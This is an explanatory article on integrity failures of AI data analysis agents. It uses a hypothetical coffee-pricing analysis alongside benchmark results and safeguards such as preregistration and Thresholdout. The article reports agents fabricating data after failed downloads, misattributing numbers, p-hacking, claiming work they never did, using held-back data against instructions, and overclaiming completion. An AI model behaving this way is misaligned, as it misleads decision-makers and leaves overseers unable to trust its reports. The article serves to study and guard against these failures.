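# Fabricated numbers, charts and analyses produced by AI data science agents

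## What an AI data analysis agent does and how its report can go wrong

A data science agent is a large language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code on data, reads the output and writes a report with tables and charts. The user supplies the data and states a goal in ordinary language. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 such systems. Most concentrated on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and over 90% had no explicit trust or safety mechanism.

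The finished report resembles a human analyst's, but it may contain numbers that no measurement or computation produced, or real numbers with the wrong label. It may also report only one favourable result from the many analyses the agent tried. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write 135 research papers, and 114 of them failed an integrity check.

A language model only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the code it writes. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), for example, each agent had a Python session that stayed open between steps, a command line and a file editor. The agent writes code, the software runs it and sends back the printed output or an error message, and the model reads that text before choosing its next step. The loop repeats until the agent writes its report or reaches a limit, which in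 that study was 250 messages or 60 minutes. One complete attempt is called a run. The experimenters fixed the hypothesis, the dataset and the quantity to estimate, and the agents decided how to clean the data and handle missing values, which variables to include and which statistical model to fit.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a grocery chain raises the price of its own-brand coffee from $8 to $9 a bag in 20 of its 40 shops on 1 March. At the end of April, a manager asks an agent whether the increase reduced sales. This example is hypothetical, but most of the errors in it resemble ones from real runs.

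The agent first loads a file of each shop's daily coffee sales since January. It may also try to download competitors' prices, since a rival's discount could explain a fall in sales. If the download fails, the agent can report the gap and carry on without those prices, or it can make them up. Making them up is fabrication, which means reporting data or results that no measurement or computation produced. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the earth sciences, describes agents that responded to a failed download by generating random numbers and storing them in variables named like model output. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents invented the contents of a file they could not download, saved the file and reported success. If the agent saves invented prices in this way, every later step can be technically correct, because the code does run on the file, but the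 invented prices still affect the estimate and the chart.

Loading can also go wrong without an error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and stated as fact that total revenue was 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750.

The agent next cleans the data. Before March, the 20 shops with the price increase sold an average of 50 bags per shop per day. Five of them sent no records afterwards, and the other 15 averaged 46. If the agent leaves out the five shops, sales appear to have fallen by 4 bags. If it treats the missing records as zeros, the average drops to 34.5 and the apparent fall is 15.5 bags. If it fills the gaps with the old average of 50, the apparent fall is 3 bags. Filling in missing values is a normal part of statistics,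 and some methods are much better than these. The failure occurs when the agent fills the gaps and the report does not mention it, which is silent imputation.

The agent then chooses a model. A sensible one here compares the shops where the price rose with the 20 where it did not. Sales in those 20 shops fell from 48 bags per shop per day to 47, so the estimated effect of the price increase is (46 − 50) − (47 − 48) = −3 bags per shop per day, or about 6% of earlier sales. This assumes that sales per shop would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the increase.

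Other analyses would be just as easy to defend. The agent could drop Easter week, adjust for the weather or look only at large shops. Each full set of such choices (which rows, variables, model and test) is a specification. Trying many specifications and reporting a favourable one as if it were the only one planned is p-hacking. This happens in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta analyse product experiments. In some sessions the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked outright for this sort of help, for instance by requesting any seven-day period with a significant result.

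The agent's code usually prints far more numbers than the report needs. In the coffee case, it might calculate revenue as well as bags sold. Daily revenue per shop went from $400 to $414 where the price rose and from $384 to $376 elsewhere, so the estimated effect on revenue is +$22, or 5.5%. An agent that picks up the wrong line of output could write that bags sold rose by 5.5%. This error is called misattribution, where a real number is reported as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the unsupported numbers in a hand-labelled sample of agents' papers were of this type.

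The written conclusion can be wrong even when every number is right. Suppose the estimate of −3 bags has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 1.8. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, then runs from about −6.5 to +0.5. The report would go too far if it concluded either that the price increase cut sales by 6%, since the interval includes zero, or that it had no effect, since the interval also includes a loss of six bags a day. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes models that consistently reported success despite clear failures. It attributes this to models judging an experiment from summary files written earlier in the run instead of from the raw logs.

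Last, the agent draws a chart. If it plots sales of 50 and 46 as bars on an axis that starts at 44, the second bar is a third as tall as the first, although sales fell by only 8%. A chart or table can also fail to match the results behind it. Daley and colleagues found that when Meta's agent wrote reports freely, it produced tables that no longer matched the evidence they described.

### P-values and repeated tries

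Most reports of this kind rely on a p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero and the model's assumptions held. The p-value for the coffee estimate is about 0.10, so if the price increase had no effect, ordinary variation would still produce a gap of 3 bags or more, in either direction, about one time in ten. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the price increase had no effect.

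By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If no effect exists, a valid test run once has a 5% chance of giving a significant result anyway, which is called a false positive.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. If no effect exists, each test has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false positive, and k independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for 5 tests and 64% for 20.

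The formula is only approximate because real specifications overlap. Twenty analyses of the coffee data would share most of their rows, so their results would tend to be correlated, which usually brings the chance below 64%. A search that responds to results can raise it again. An agent that sees p = 0.06 and then removes the day that most weakens the result has a much better than 5% chance of getting p below 0.05 on its next try. Readers also need to know k to apply the formula, and a p-hacked report omits it.

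These problems are not new to statistics, but agents have made the search much faster. Daley and colleagues point out that analysts' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone made, whereas an agent can try another metric or time window in seconds. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also raises the concern that selective analysis becomes much harder to detect.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey data and asked one for evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to stick to defensible choices, but they could vary the weighting, the sample, the adjustment variables and the construction of the outcome. One reached p = 0.0006 and the other p = 0.855. This toy experiment used a single pair of agents and told each which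 answer to reach, so it shows how much defensible choices can change a result, not how often agents exploit this. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often agents report false findings. On simulated financial data with no true predictor, all four agents reported a successful forecast more often than a conventional test did.

### What a run leaves behind

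Besides the report, a run normally produces code, a log and some result files. The log records the agent's messages, code, tool calls and outputs. The code writes the result files during the run, and the reported numbers should come from them. For the coffee analysis, there might be a script, a small table with the estimate of −3 and its standard error of 1.8, and a log that shows whether the agent also tried dropping Easter week.

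Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, whereas they could question a human analyst about the work. From the report alone, they cannot tell a computed number from an invented one. A language model writes digits the same way it writes words. It may copy "−3.0" from the output of a regression, or it may produce "−3.0" because a figure of about that size fits the sentence. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes an agent that gave an inland city's distance from the coast as "approximately 392 kilometres", although the data it had received contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the model's general knowledge and looked just like the numbers that came from the data.

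Decimal places and confidence intervals don't show that a result was computed, since a model can make those up. One remedy, used in Meta's system, is to have ordinary code compute every number in the report's tables and figures. The model chooses which procedures to run, and the reporting tool rejects any table or figure that doesn't link back to the output of an analysis tool. When an agent writes its report freely, readers have no guarantee that code computed the numbers.

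Access to the result files reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes agents that wrote made-up contents to output files in the required format after their simulation code crashed or ran too slowly. This is hard to spot from the final files alone. A number that appears in no result file may still be genuine, because the code may have computed it without saving it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore labelled such numbers "not found" and did not count them as proof of fabrication.

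### Fabrication, error and deception

A number is fabricated if no computation produced it, which leaves readers nothing to check or correct. The term implies nothing about intent. An honest error, by contrast, comes from a real computation. If the agent's code counts returned bags of coffee as sales, the estimate is wrong, but anyone who reads the code can find the mistake and correct it.

Researchers define fabrication differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Kaynar and colleagues label an answer "fabricated" if it asserts any wrong or unsupported value. Their revenue total of 32,000 therefore counts as fabricated, even though the agent correctly summed the rows it had received. Under the narrower definition, it is an error caused by incomplete data.

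Some cases are hard to classify under any definition of fabrication. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of published animal-feeding trials when its web tool reported that it could not read the numerical tables in one source. The agent worked out the missing averages from partial descriptions and an assumed weight gain for the control group, then reported pooled effects with confidence intervals and p-values. The agent labelled this step a "reconstruction" in its code, and some of its other inputs were genuine. But the main conclusion rested on numbers that nobody had measured, and the confidence intervals made them look more precise than they were.

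Deception also requires an aim of making the reader believe something false. Someone reading a log can see that an agent reported work it never did, but can't easily tell why. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid this question by measuring overclaiming, which they define as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* applies the word "deception" to agents that hide a failed download. For the manager with the coffee report, whether the number can support a pricing decision depends on where it came from, not on the agent's motive.

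### Why agents might do this

The most common explanation is that training rewards work that looks complete. Smyth and colleagues suggest that on easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it done go together, so training never has to separate them. As tasks get harder, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it stays easy. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI, which attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Ryan Greenblatt speculates similarly in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* and calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI gives made-up research results as an example of misbehaviour in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and partly blames "overeagerness to complete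 the task".

Benchmarks may add to the problem. According to *Fisher-R1* (2026), many benchmarks for data analysis agents check whether the code runs and whether the final answer or prediction is accurate, but not whether the statistical method suits the data. A developer who tunes an agent to such benchmarks gets little warning when its analysis is invalid.

A failed step may also lead an agent to fabricate results. If the code that should produce a table or file crashes, the agent can still satisfy the required format by filling in plausible contents. *PRBench* links this to long runs, in which agents drift from their original instructions and fall back on shortcuts. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents mostly admitted that they had failed when a tool refused access outright, but were much more likely to give a confident wrong answer when it returned only part of the data.

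## How often agents' reports fail integrity checks

The 114 failed papers mentioned earlier come from *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues in which nine agents each wrote 15 research papers. A language model acting as reviewer graded all 135 papers and failed 84% of them on integrity. The best agent passed on 11 of its 15 papers, and six agents never passed. These rates are a fair starting estimate for long, open-ended research projects. They probably overstate the risk for routine analyses like the coffee report, though there is much less evidence about those.

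### How *Into the Unknown* works

The 15 problems come from ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Starting from their own papers, they proposed follow-up studies that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a measurement strategy that reconstructs a function faster than existing ones. The others are in fields including plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science, and all of them need only a computer.

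Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a written specification of the follow-up. It had to return a new paper, the code behind it and the logs. Agents had internet access and no time limit. Because they often stopped before finishing, the software could relaunch them for up to five rounds in the same workspace.

Unsolved problems have no reference answers, so Lee and colleagues graded the papers against conditions fixed in advance. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and grading rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The integrity rubric covers, for example, whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the method in the paper matches the code. The agents received these rules in the specification, including the rule that every number must trace to a log entry.

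GPT-6 Astra, run as an agent that could inspect the files, graded every paper four times. A paper passed an item if at least three gradings passed it. On the items that didn't concern integrity, only one of the 135 papers was complete, including its files, and none met the scientist's standard. A paper that passes on integrity may therefore still fail to answer the question.

### Pass rates

The table gives each agent's results on the integrity rubric, with the median run times that Alfaqeeh and colleagues report.

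| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of items (of 15) | Median run time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
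| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |

The headline figure of 114 failures is based on strict grading, under which a paper fails if it fails any integrity item. The rubric has about 18 such items per paper, so even an agent that passed each item 90% of the time would pass all 18 on only 15% of papers (0.9^18), assuming its failures were independent.

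The more lenient grading passes a paper that satisfies at least 90% of the items, which in practice allows one failed item or occasionally two. This raises Claude Opus 5.5's passes from 4 to 9, so five of its papers failed only one or two items. None of the bottom six agents' 90 papers reached 90%, and on average they failed more than a third of the items. Overall, 104 of the 135 papers still fail under the lenient rule.

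A longer report gives an agent more chances to fail, which matters when applying these results to other kinds of report. A short business report might contain only five claims that a reviewer would check this way. At 90% per claim, it would have a 59% chance of passing every check, compared with 15% for the 18-item paper. The true rate per claim could be higher or lower for business work.

Fifteen papers per agent is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 45% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra, and 0% to about 22% for an agent that never passed. The top agent is therefore clearly ahead of the bottom six, but the sample is too small to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5.5. No Google model was tested.

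### What the failed papers got wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the violations in the 114 failed papers into seven overlapping categories. Three of them dominate:

- In 90 papers, the text did not match the code.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the paper claimed work that the agent had not done.

Another 15 papers misreported the results of the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. Only two, from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, presented hard-coded results (numbers typed into the code) as if the code had computed them.

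Alfaqeeh and colleagues give several examples of such violations from the AI reviewer's written justifications. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Another claimed ten repetitions with different random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" across conditions when the recorded schedules differed, and a fourth described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

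Some of these errors matter much more than others. Running nine repetitions instead of ten would rarely change a conclusion, but leaving out part of the model could change what the result means. Under strict grading, a paper fails in either case. So 84% of the papers had at least one integrity violation, but the share with a wrong main conclusion could be quite different.

The low count for hard-coded results suggests that agents rarely invented results outright here, which is consistent with the earlier finding that most unsupported numbers were misattributed. But agents in this benchmark started with working code and data, so they had less reason to invent inputs than an agent whose download fails.

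Papers also rarely failed the items that tested for selective reporting (5%), but that figure is probably too low. The AI reviewer can't catch an agent that reported only its best attempt unless the other attempts left some trace in the files.

### Why longer runs were not better

At first glance, longer runs in this benchmark seem to produce less reliable reports. The median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed on integrity and 9.2 hours for papers that failed.

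The link between run time and integrity items passed mostly reflects differences between agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 were the slowest and passed few items, while GPT-6 Astra was the fastest and passed the most. Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent and found almost no relationship between run time and the share of integrity items passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same in a regression that adjusted for the agent and the research problem.

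A reviewer who knows which agent produced a report has little reason to trust it more or less because the run was long. The agents chose when to stop, so these comparisons can't show what would happen if someone made the same agent work longer.

### How much the result depends on the grader

GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's agents still did best. The top of the ranking may therefore be more reliable than the failure rate.

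Lee and colleagues also compared the grading with the judgments of the scientists who had proposed the problems. The scientists read papers from three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which. The grader agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved the goal of the follow-up. The scientists also listed major weaknesses as a journal reviewer would, and the grader agreed with 83% of those that the rubrics covered. This supports the grading of scientific content, but it is weaker support for the integrity grades because the scientists were not asked to audit logs for false claims.

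### The older 80% figure

An earlier, widely repeated estimate that agents fabricate results about 80% of the time comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 machine learning research tasks. *MLR-Bench* tested the experimental stage on only ten of those tasks, using one coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

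As in *PRBench*, the agent often invented results after its code crashed, even when it was instructed not to. Human reviewers caught some cases by reading only the paper. One reviewer noticed that random guessing had scored 0.65, when it should have scored close to 0.5. An AI reviewer with access to the code and logs caught more cases.

The 80% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old. It also can't be compared directly with the 84% from *Into the Unknown*, so the two figures don't show that agents' honesty has stayed the same. Chen and colleagues counted results based on made-up data, whereas most of the 2026 failures were mismatches between a real experiment and its description.

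Newer models still invent data when the real data are missing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave seven models tasks that they could not complete honestly as specified. In three scenarios the source file was empty, and every model generated synthetic data and delivered a substantive report. In one case, a file of sensor readings had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C. These scenarios were designed to provoke fabrication, so they don't show how often it happens in normal use. They do suggest that a reviewer should consider fabrication much more likely when an agent's inputs may have been missing or empty.

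### Why accuracy scores don't answer the question

Integrity benchmarks test whether a data science agent's report truthfully describes what the agent did and what it could not do. Vendors can usually show accuracy scores, which many other benchmarks provide. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), for example, tests agents on realistic company data. A question may require the agent to extract facts from free text, combine two databases and match records whose identifiers have different formats. Such tests are useful for choosing an agent that can do the work.

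If an accuracy benchmark for the coffee example lists −3 bags per shop per day as the correct answer, an agent that guesses −3 without opening the file gets full marks. An agent that reports the missing records from five shops and declines to give an estimate gets no marks, although its report would be more useful to the manager.

Agents often answer correctly without the data. When *DSGym* (2026) withheld the data files from agents on three established benchmarks, performance fell by an average of 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. Agents therefore kept more than half of their performance on the first two. They may have seen the questions in training, or relied on general knowledge or on patterns in the wording. Answers produced this way are fabricated in the sense used here, even when they are correct.

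An agent can also read the data but run the wrong analysis. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) points out that a database query can run without error even when the agent has misunderstood which column the question refers to. A benchmark that checks only the final answer will miss this mistake if the answer happens to be correct.

Accuracy benchmarks also exclude many of the cases that would test honesty. *DSAEval* (2026) rejected 1,780 of its 2,421 candidate problems, for reasons that included missing files, corrupted data and questions that depended on information the agent didn't have. Excluding such problems makes sense in a test of skill, because nobody can score an answer to an impossible question. But real requests often have these defects, and an agent's score on the remaining 641 problems is weak evidence of whether it would disclose them.

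### Evidence from more ordinary requests

Several 2026 benchmarks come closer to everyday use. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 178 requests, which users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial scientific agent. About 70% of the requests came with attached files. Three AI reviewers examined the transcript and output files of every run and tagged the failures they saw. They tagged overclaiming most often, in 31.4% of assessments. It was more common when the request had attachments (33.9%) than when it had none (25.4%).

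The rate varied between models, from 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. General ability did not explain the differences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly equal overall quality scores, but the reviewers tagged Claude Opus 5 for overclaiming in 32.6% of assessments and GPT-5.6 Luna in 9.7%. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model's reports are honest.

Fabrication was less common than overclaiming. The published overlaps between tags imply that the reviewers tagged about 6% of assessments for fabricated results. Of those, 94% were also tagged for overclaiming.

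These rates are rough. At least one of the three AI reviewers tagged 54.4% of runs as overclaiming, but all three agreed on only 12.9%. No human scored the runs. One of the reviewers, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models being tested. It was the strictest reviewer overall but noticeably less strict with its own work than with other models', so its low rate may be an underestimate. Brueckner and colleagues work for K-Dense, the company that runs the service, although they tested the models without its product's special tools.

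Smyth and colleagues had agents review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agents left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Runs that overclaimed were more likely to miss defects the experimenters had planted than runs that opened every file. An agent that must combine 40 shops' sales files could fail in the same way, although reviewing files is not the same as statistical analysis.

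*Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tests agents on business optimization problems and checks, among other things, whether the submitted code reproduces the results in the report. Models did relatively well on this measure but worse on formulating the problem correctly. Their reports tended to describe the actual output faithfully even when the solution was poor, so a bad method may be a bigger risk than false numbers in this kind of work.

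Another approach is to include questions that an honest agent should not answer directly. Morris Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built 400 tasks on two synthetic company databases. In about half of them, the right response is to ask for clarification, say that the question can't be answered from the data, or refuse. Some questions have two valid business definitions, and others concern data that the company doesn't hold. On an 80-task test, a small model with explicit rules and automatic checks scored 24 percentage points higher than a larger model without them, which shows the value of the whole system rather than of the smaller model.

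None of these studies gives a failure rate for routine business reports by current agents. A company can estimate its own rate by auditing a random sample of past reports against their code and logs. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even 20 passes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

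## Before the run: plans, held-back data and records

Some failures, such as hidden attempts and altered raw data, are much easier to prevent than to detect in a finished report. The person who commissions the analysis can guard against them before the agent sees any data.

| Set up before the run | Failure it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Written analysis plan | Changing the outcome, exclusions or model after seeing results | Analyses tried before the plan's date |
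| Held-back data | Findings that fit only the data the agent explored | Errors that affect all the data |
| Scrambled labels until the code is final | Choosing a method because of the answer it gives | Labels the agent can work out from other columns |
| Read-only raw data with file hashes | Altered or substituted inputs | Data that were already wrong |
| Full record of runs, with result files written by code | Hidden attempts and numbers with no source | Mistakes in the code |

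### A plan for the coffee analysis

Preregistration means fixing and time-stamping the analysis plan before anyone can see the results. One paragraph is enough for the coffee example:

> The outcome is bags of own-brand coffee sold per shop per day, minus returns, from 1 January to 30 April. Exclude only days when a shop was closed. Do not fill in missing records. If a shop has no records after 1 March, leave it out of both periods and report how many such shops each group has. For the model, subtract each shop's average daily sales before 1 March from its average daily sales afterwards. Then compare the mean change in the shops where the price rose with the mean change in the others, using a two-sided Welch t-test (a standard comparison of two averages) at the 5% level. The stopping rule is to run this once, after the 30 April records arrive, and report the estimate and 95% confidence interval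 whatever they are. Label every other analysis exploratory.

With this plan in place, the agent can't switch to revenue because the result for bags sold was disappointing, or drop Easter week because that lowers the p-value. The rule on missing records fixes how the agent handles them, a choice that changed the apparent fall in sales from 3 bags to 15.5. The stopping rule prevents the agent from adding data week by week until the result becomes significant.

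A plan should be short. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, recommends including only what helps a reader separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. Code should be included even if it makes the plan longer, because it removes ambiguity that prose leaves. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* recommends that a plan include analysis code and a mock dataset. An agent can write the code quickly if it gets a mock file with the right column names and made-up values. The manager should delete that file before the real run, since an agent that fails to load the sales data might use the mock data instead.

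Someone also has to compare the report with the plan. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 early preregistered studies in psychology and found that 25 had departed from their plans and only one had disclosed every departure. A departure may be an improvement, but readers need to know about it.

### Why a time stamp proves little

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants can't have tried 20 analyses first. But if the coffee manager's sales file is already on the server, an agent could run dozens of specifications in a few minutes, pick one and then write a "plan" that describes it. The time stamp would show when the plan was saved, but not whether the agent had already analyzed the data.

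*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses this problem for behavioural experiments that use AI agents as participants. Some economists have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers can try. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

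Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their earlier attempts in the plan, including how many prompts and models they tried. That helps with honest researchers, and dishonest ones take some risk by putting a false statement on the record. But the requirement still relies on people reporting their own behaviour.

A manager who controls the data can do better by giving the agent only the column names and mock file until the plan is saved. The log then shows that this agent had no earlier access, but not that nobody used another agent on the same file. An outside reader therefore has less reason for confidence than the manager. The strongest option is to save the plan before 1 March, while the sales it concerns are still in the future.

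### Preregistering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another way to commit to a plan before the results can exist, for studies that use a language model to generate or label data. Suppose the grocery chain has a model sort customer comments by whether they complain about the coffee's price. An analyst could reword the prompt until the number of complaints looks high or low enough, then report only that prompt.

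Under the proposal, researchers first develop their prompt and analysis on current models. They then preregister the full procedure, including the prompt, the model settings, the treatment of unusable answers and the statistical test. They also specify which future models will qualify, precisely enough that an outsider could apply the rule. They run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt to it.

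The proposal would not help the main coffee analysis. A newer model would produce new labels for the comments, but the sales records would stay the same.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, so the correct share was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. They tested 20 models and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

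In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diet task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had hacked the last model before that date, and six failed on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

Chance probably explains much of the diet result. A model answering by coin flip would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Across all models, 140 of the 184 valid diet results (76%) fell below the threshold, so a configuration that had just "worked" was about as likely as any other to fail on the next model. This still supports committing in advance, because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat. It is weaker evidence that a prompt that truly biases one model will fail to bias the next.

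The protection is also incomplete. When the researchers simulated an analyst who preregistered the most promising configuration, the share of hacks blocked fell to as low as about 60% in some settings. An analyst could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded, although some registries try to detect this. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan doesn't solve the problem, since four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one configuration. Both tests used two-way labels on 100 items, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of task. The delay is fairly short, with a median wait of about ten days for the next qualifying model.

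### Held-back data and how they wear out

Held-back data are hidden from the agent until its analysis is final. The agent explores the rest freely, settles on one analysis and runs it once on the held-back data. A pattern that arose by chance in the explored data usually won't reappear in the held-back data.

For the coffee analysis, the manager could randomly hold back ten shops from each group. These should be whole shops, because days from the same shop resemble each other and a random selection of days would not be a fresh test. Using half the shops would make the estimate less precise. The standard error would rise from 1.8 bags to about 2.5, and an estimate of −3 would have a p-value of about 0.24 instead of 0.10. The manager could instead use all 40 shops for exploration and wait for May's sales to test the result.

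The held-back file should be stored where the agent can't reach it, because an instruction not to use it isn't enough. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues recorded 23 of 135 papers in which the agent had used held-back data during development.

Held-back data also lose their value with repeated use. If the agent changes a model after seeing a poor score on them, the new model depends partly on those data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where competitors adjust their models to a public score and the score keeps improving while true performance does not.

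In the research paper *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used pure noise to measure how much reusing held-back data can inflate a model's apparent accuracy. They generated 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data (the part open to exploration), then kept only those that showed the same correlation in the held-back data. A model built from 500 of these variables appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but it was right only half the time on fresh data. The held-back score was misleading because the analyst had already used those data to choose the model's variables.

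The damage depends on how much each answer reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple bound. After k yes-or-no answers, the agent could have received any of 2^k sequences of answers, and each could lead it to a different next test. If any one test has a probability β of misleading on fresh data, the probability that the next test misleads is at most 2^k × β. With three earlier answers, the bound is 40% for β = 0.05 and 0.8% for β = 0.001, so a much stricter test can allow for a few earlier answers.

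### The reusable holdout

To allow many more checks, Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout. Software stands between the analyst and the held-back data and reveals as little as possible. It works as follows:

1. The agent submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a model.
2. The software calculates it on the training data and on the held-back data, and takes the gap between the two.
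3. It compares the gap with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, the software returns the training value. The agent learns only that the two values roughly agree.
5. If the gap is above it, the software returns the held-back value with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

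Suppose the grocery chain has records for 20,000 loyalty-card customers and wants to predict who will stop buying the coffee. The software holds back 10,000 of them, uses a threshold of 0.04 and starts with a budget of 10. The agent submits three models (the numbers are hypothetical):

| Model | Training accuracy | Held-back accuracy | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
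| First | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Second | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.036 | 0.706 | 9 |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.73 | 9 |

The second model looked like a big improvement, but Thresholdout's answer shows that most of the gain was specific to the training data. Thresholdout catches large errors like this one, but it misses small ones. In the third row, it returns 0.73 although the held-back accuracy is 0.70, because the gap of 0.03 is within the tolerance.

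The noise prevents the agent from learning the held-back data piece by piece. Without it, an agent could make tiny changes to a model and see exactly when the answer switched. The method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one person. Changing a single customer's record barely changes the probability of any answer.

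Under the guarantee in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-back set, as long as the number that fail (and so use up the budget) stays below roughly the square of that size. When they repeated the pure-noise experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04 of the truth. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst could still build a good model.

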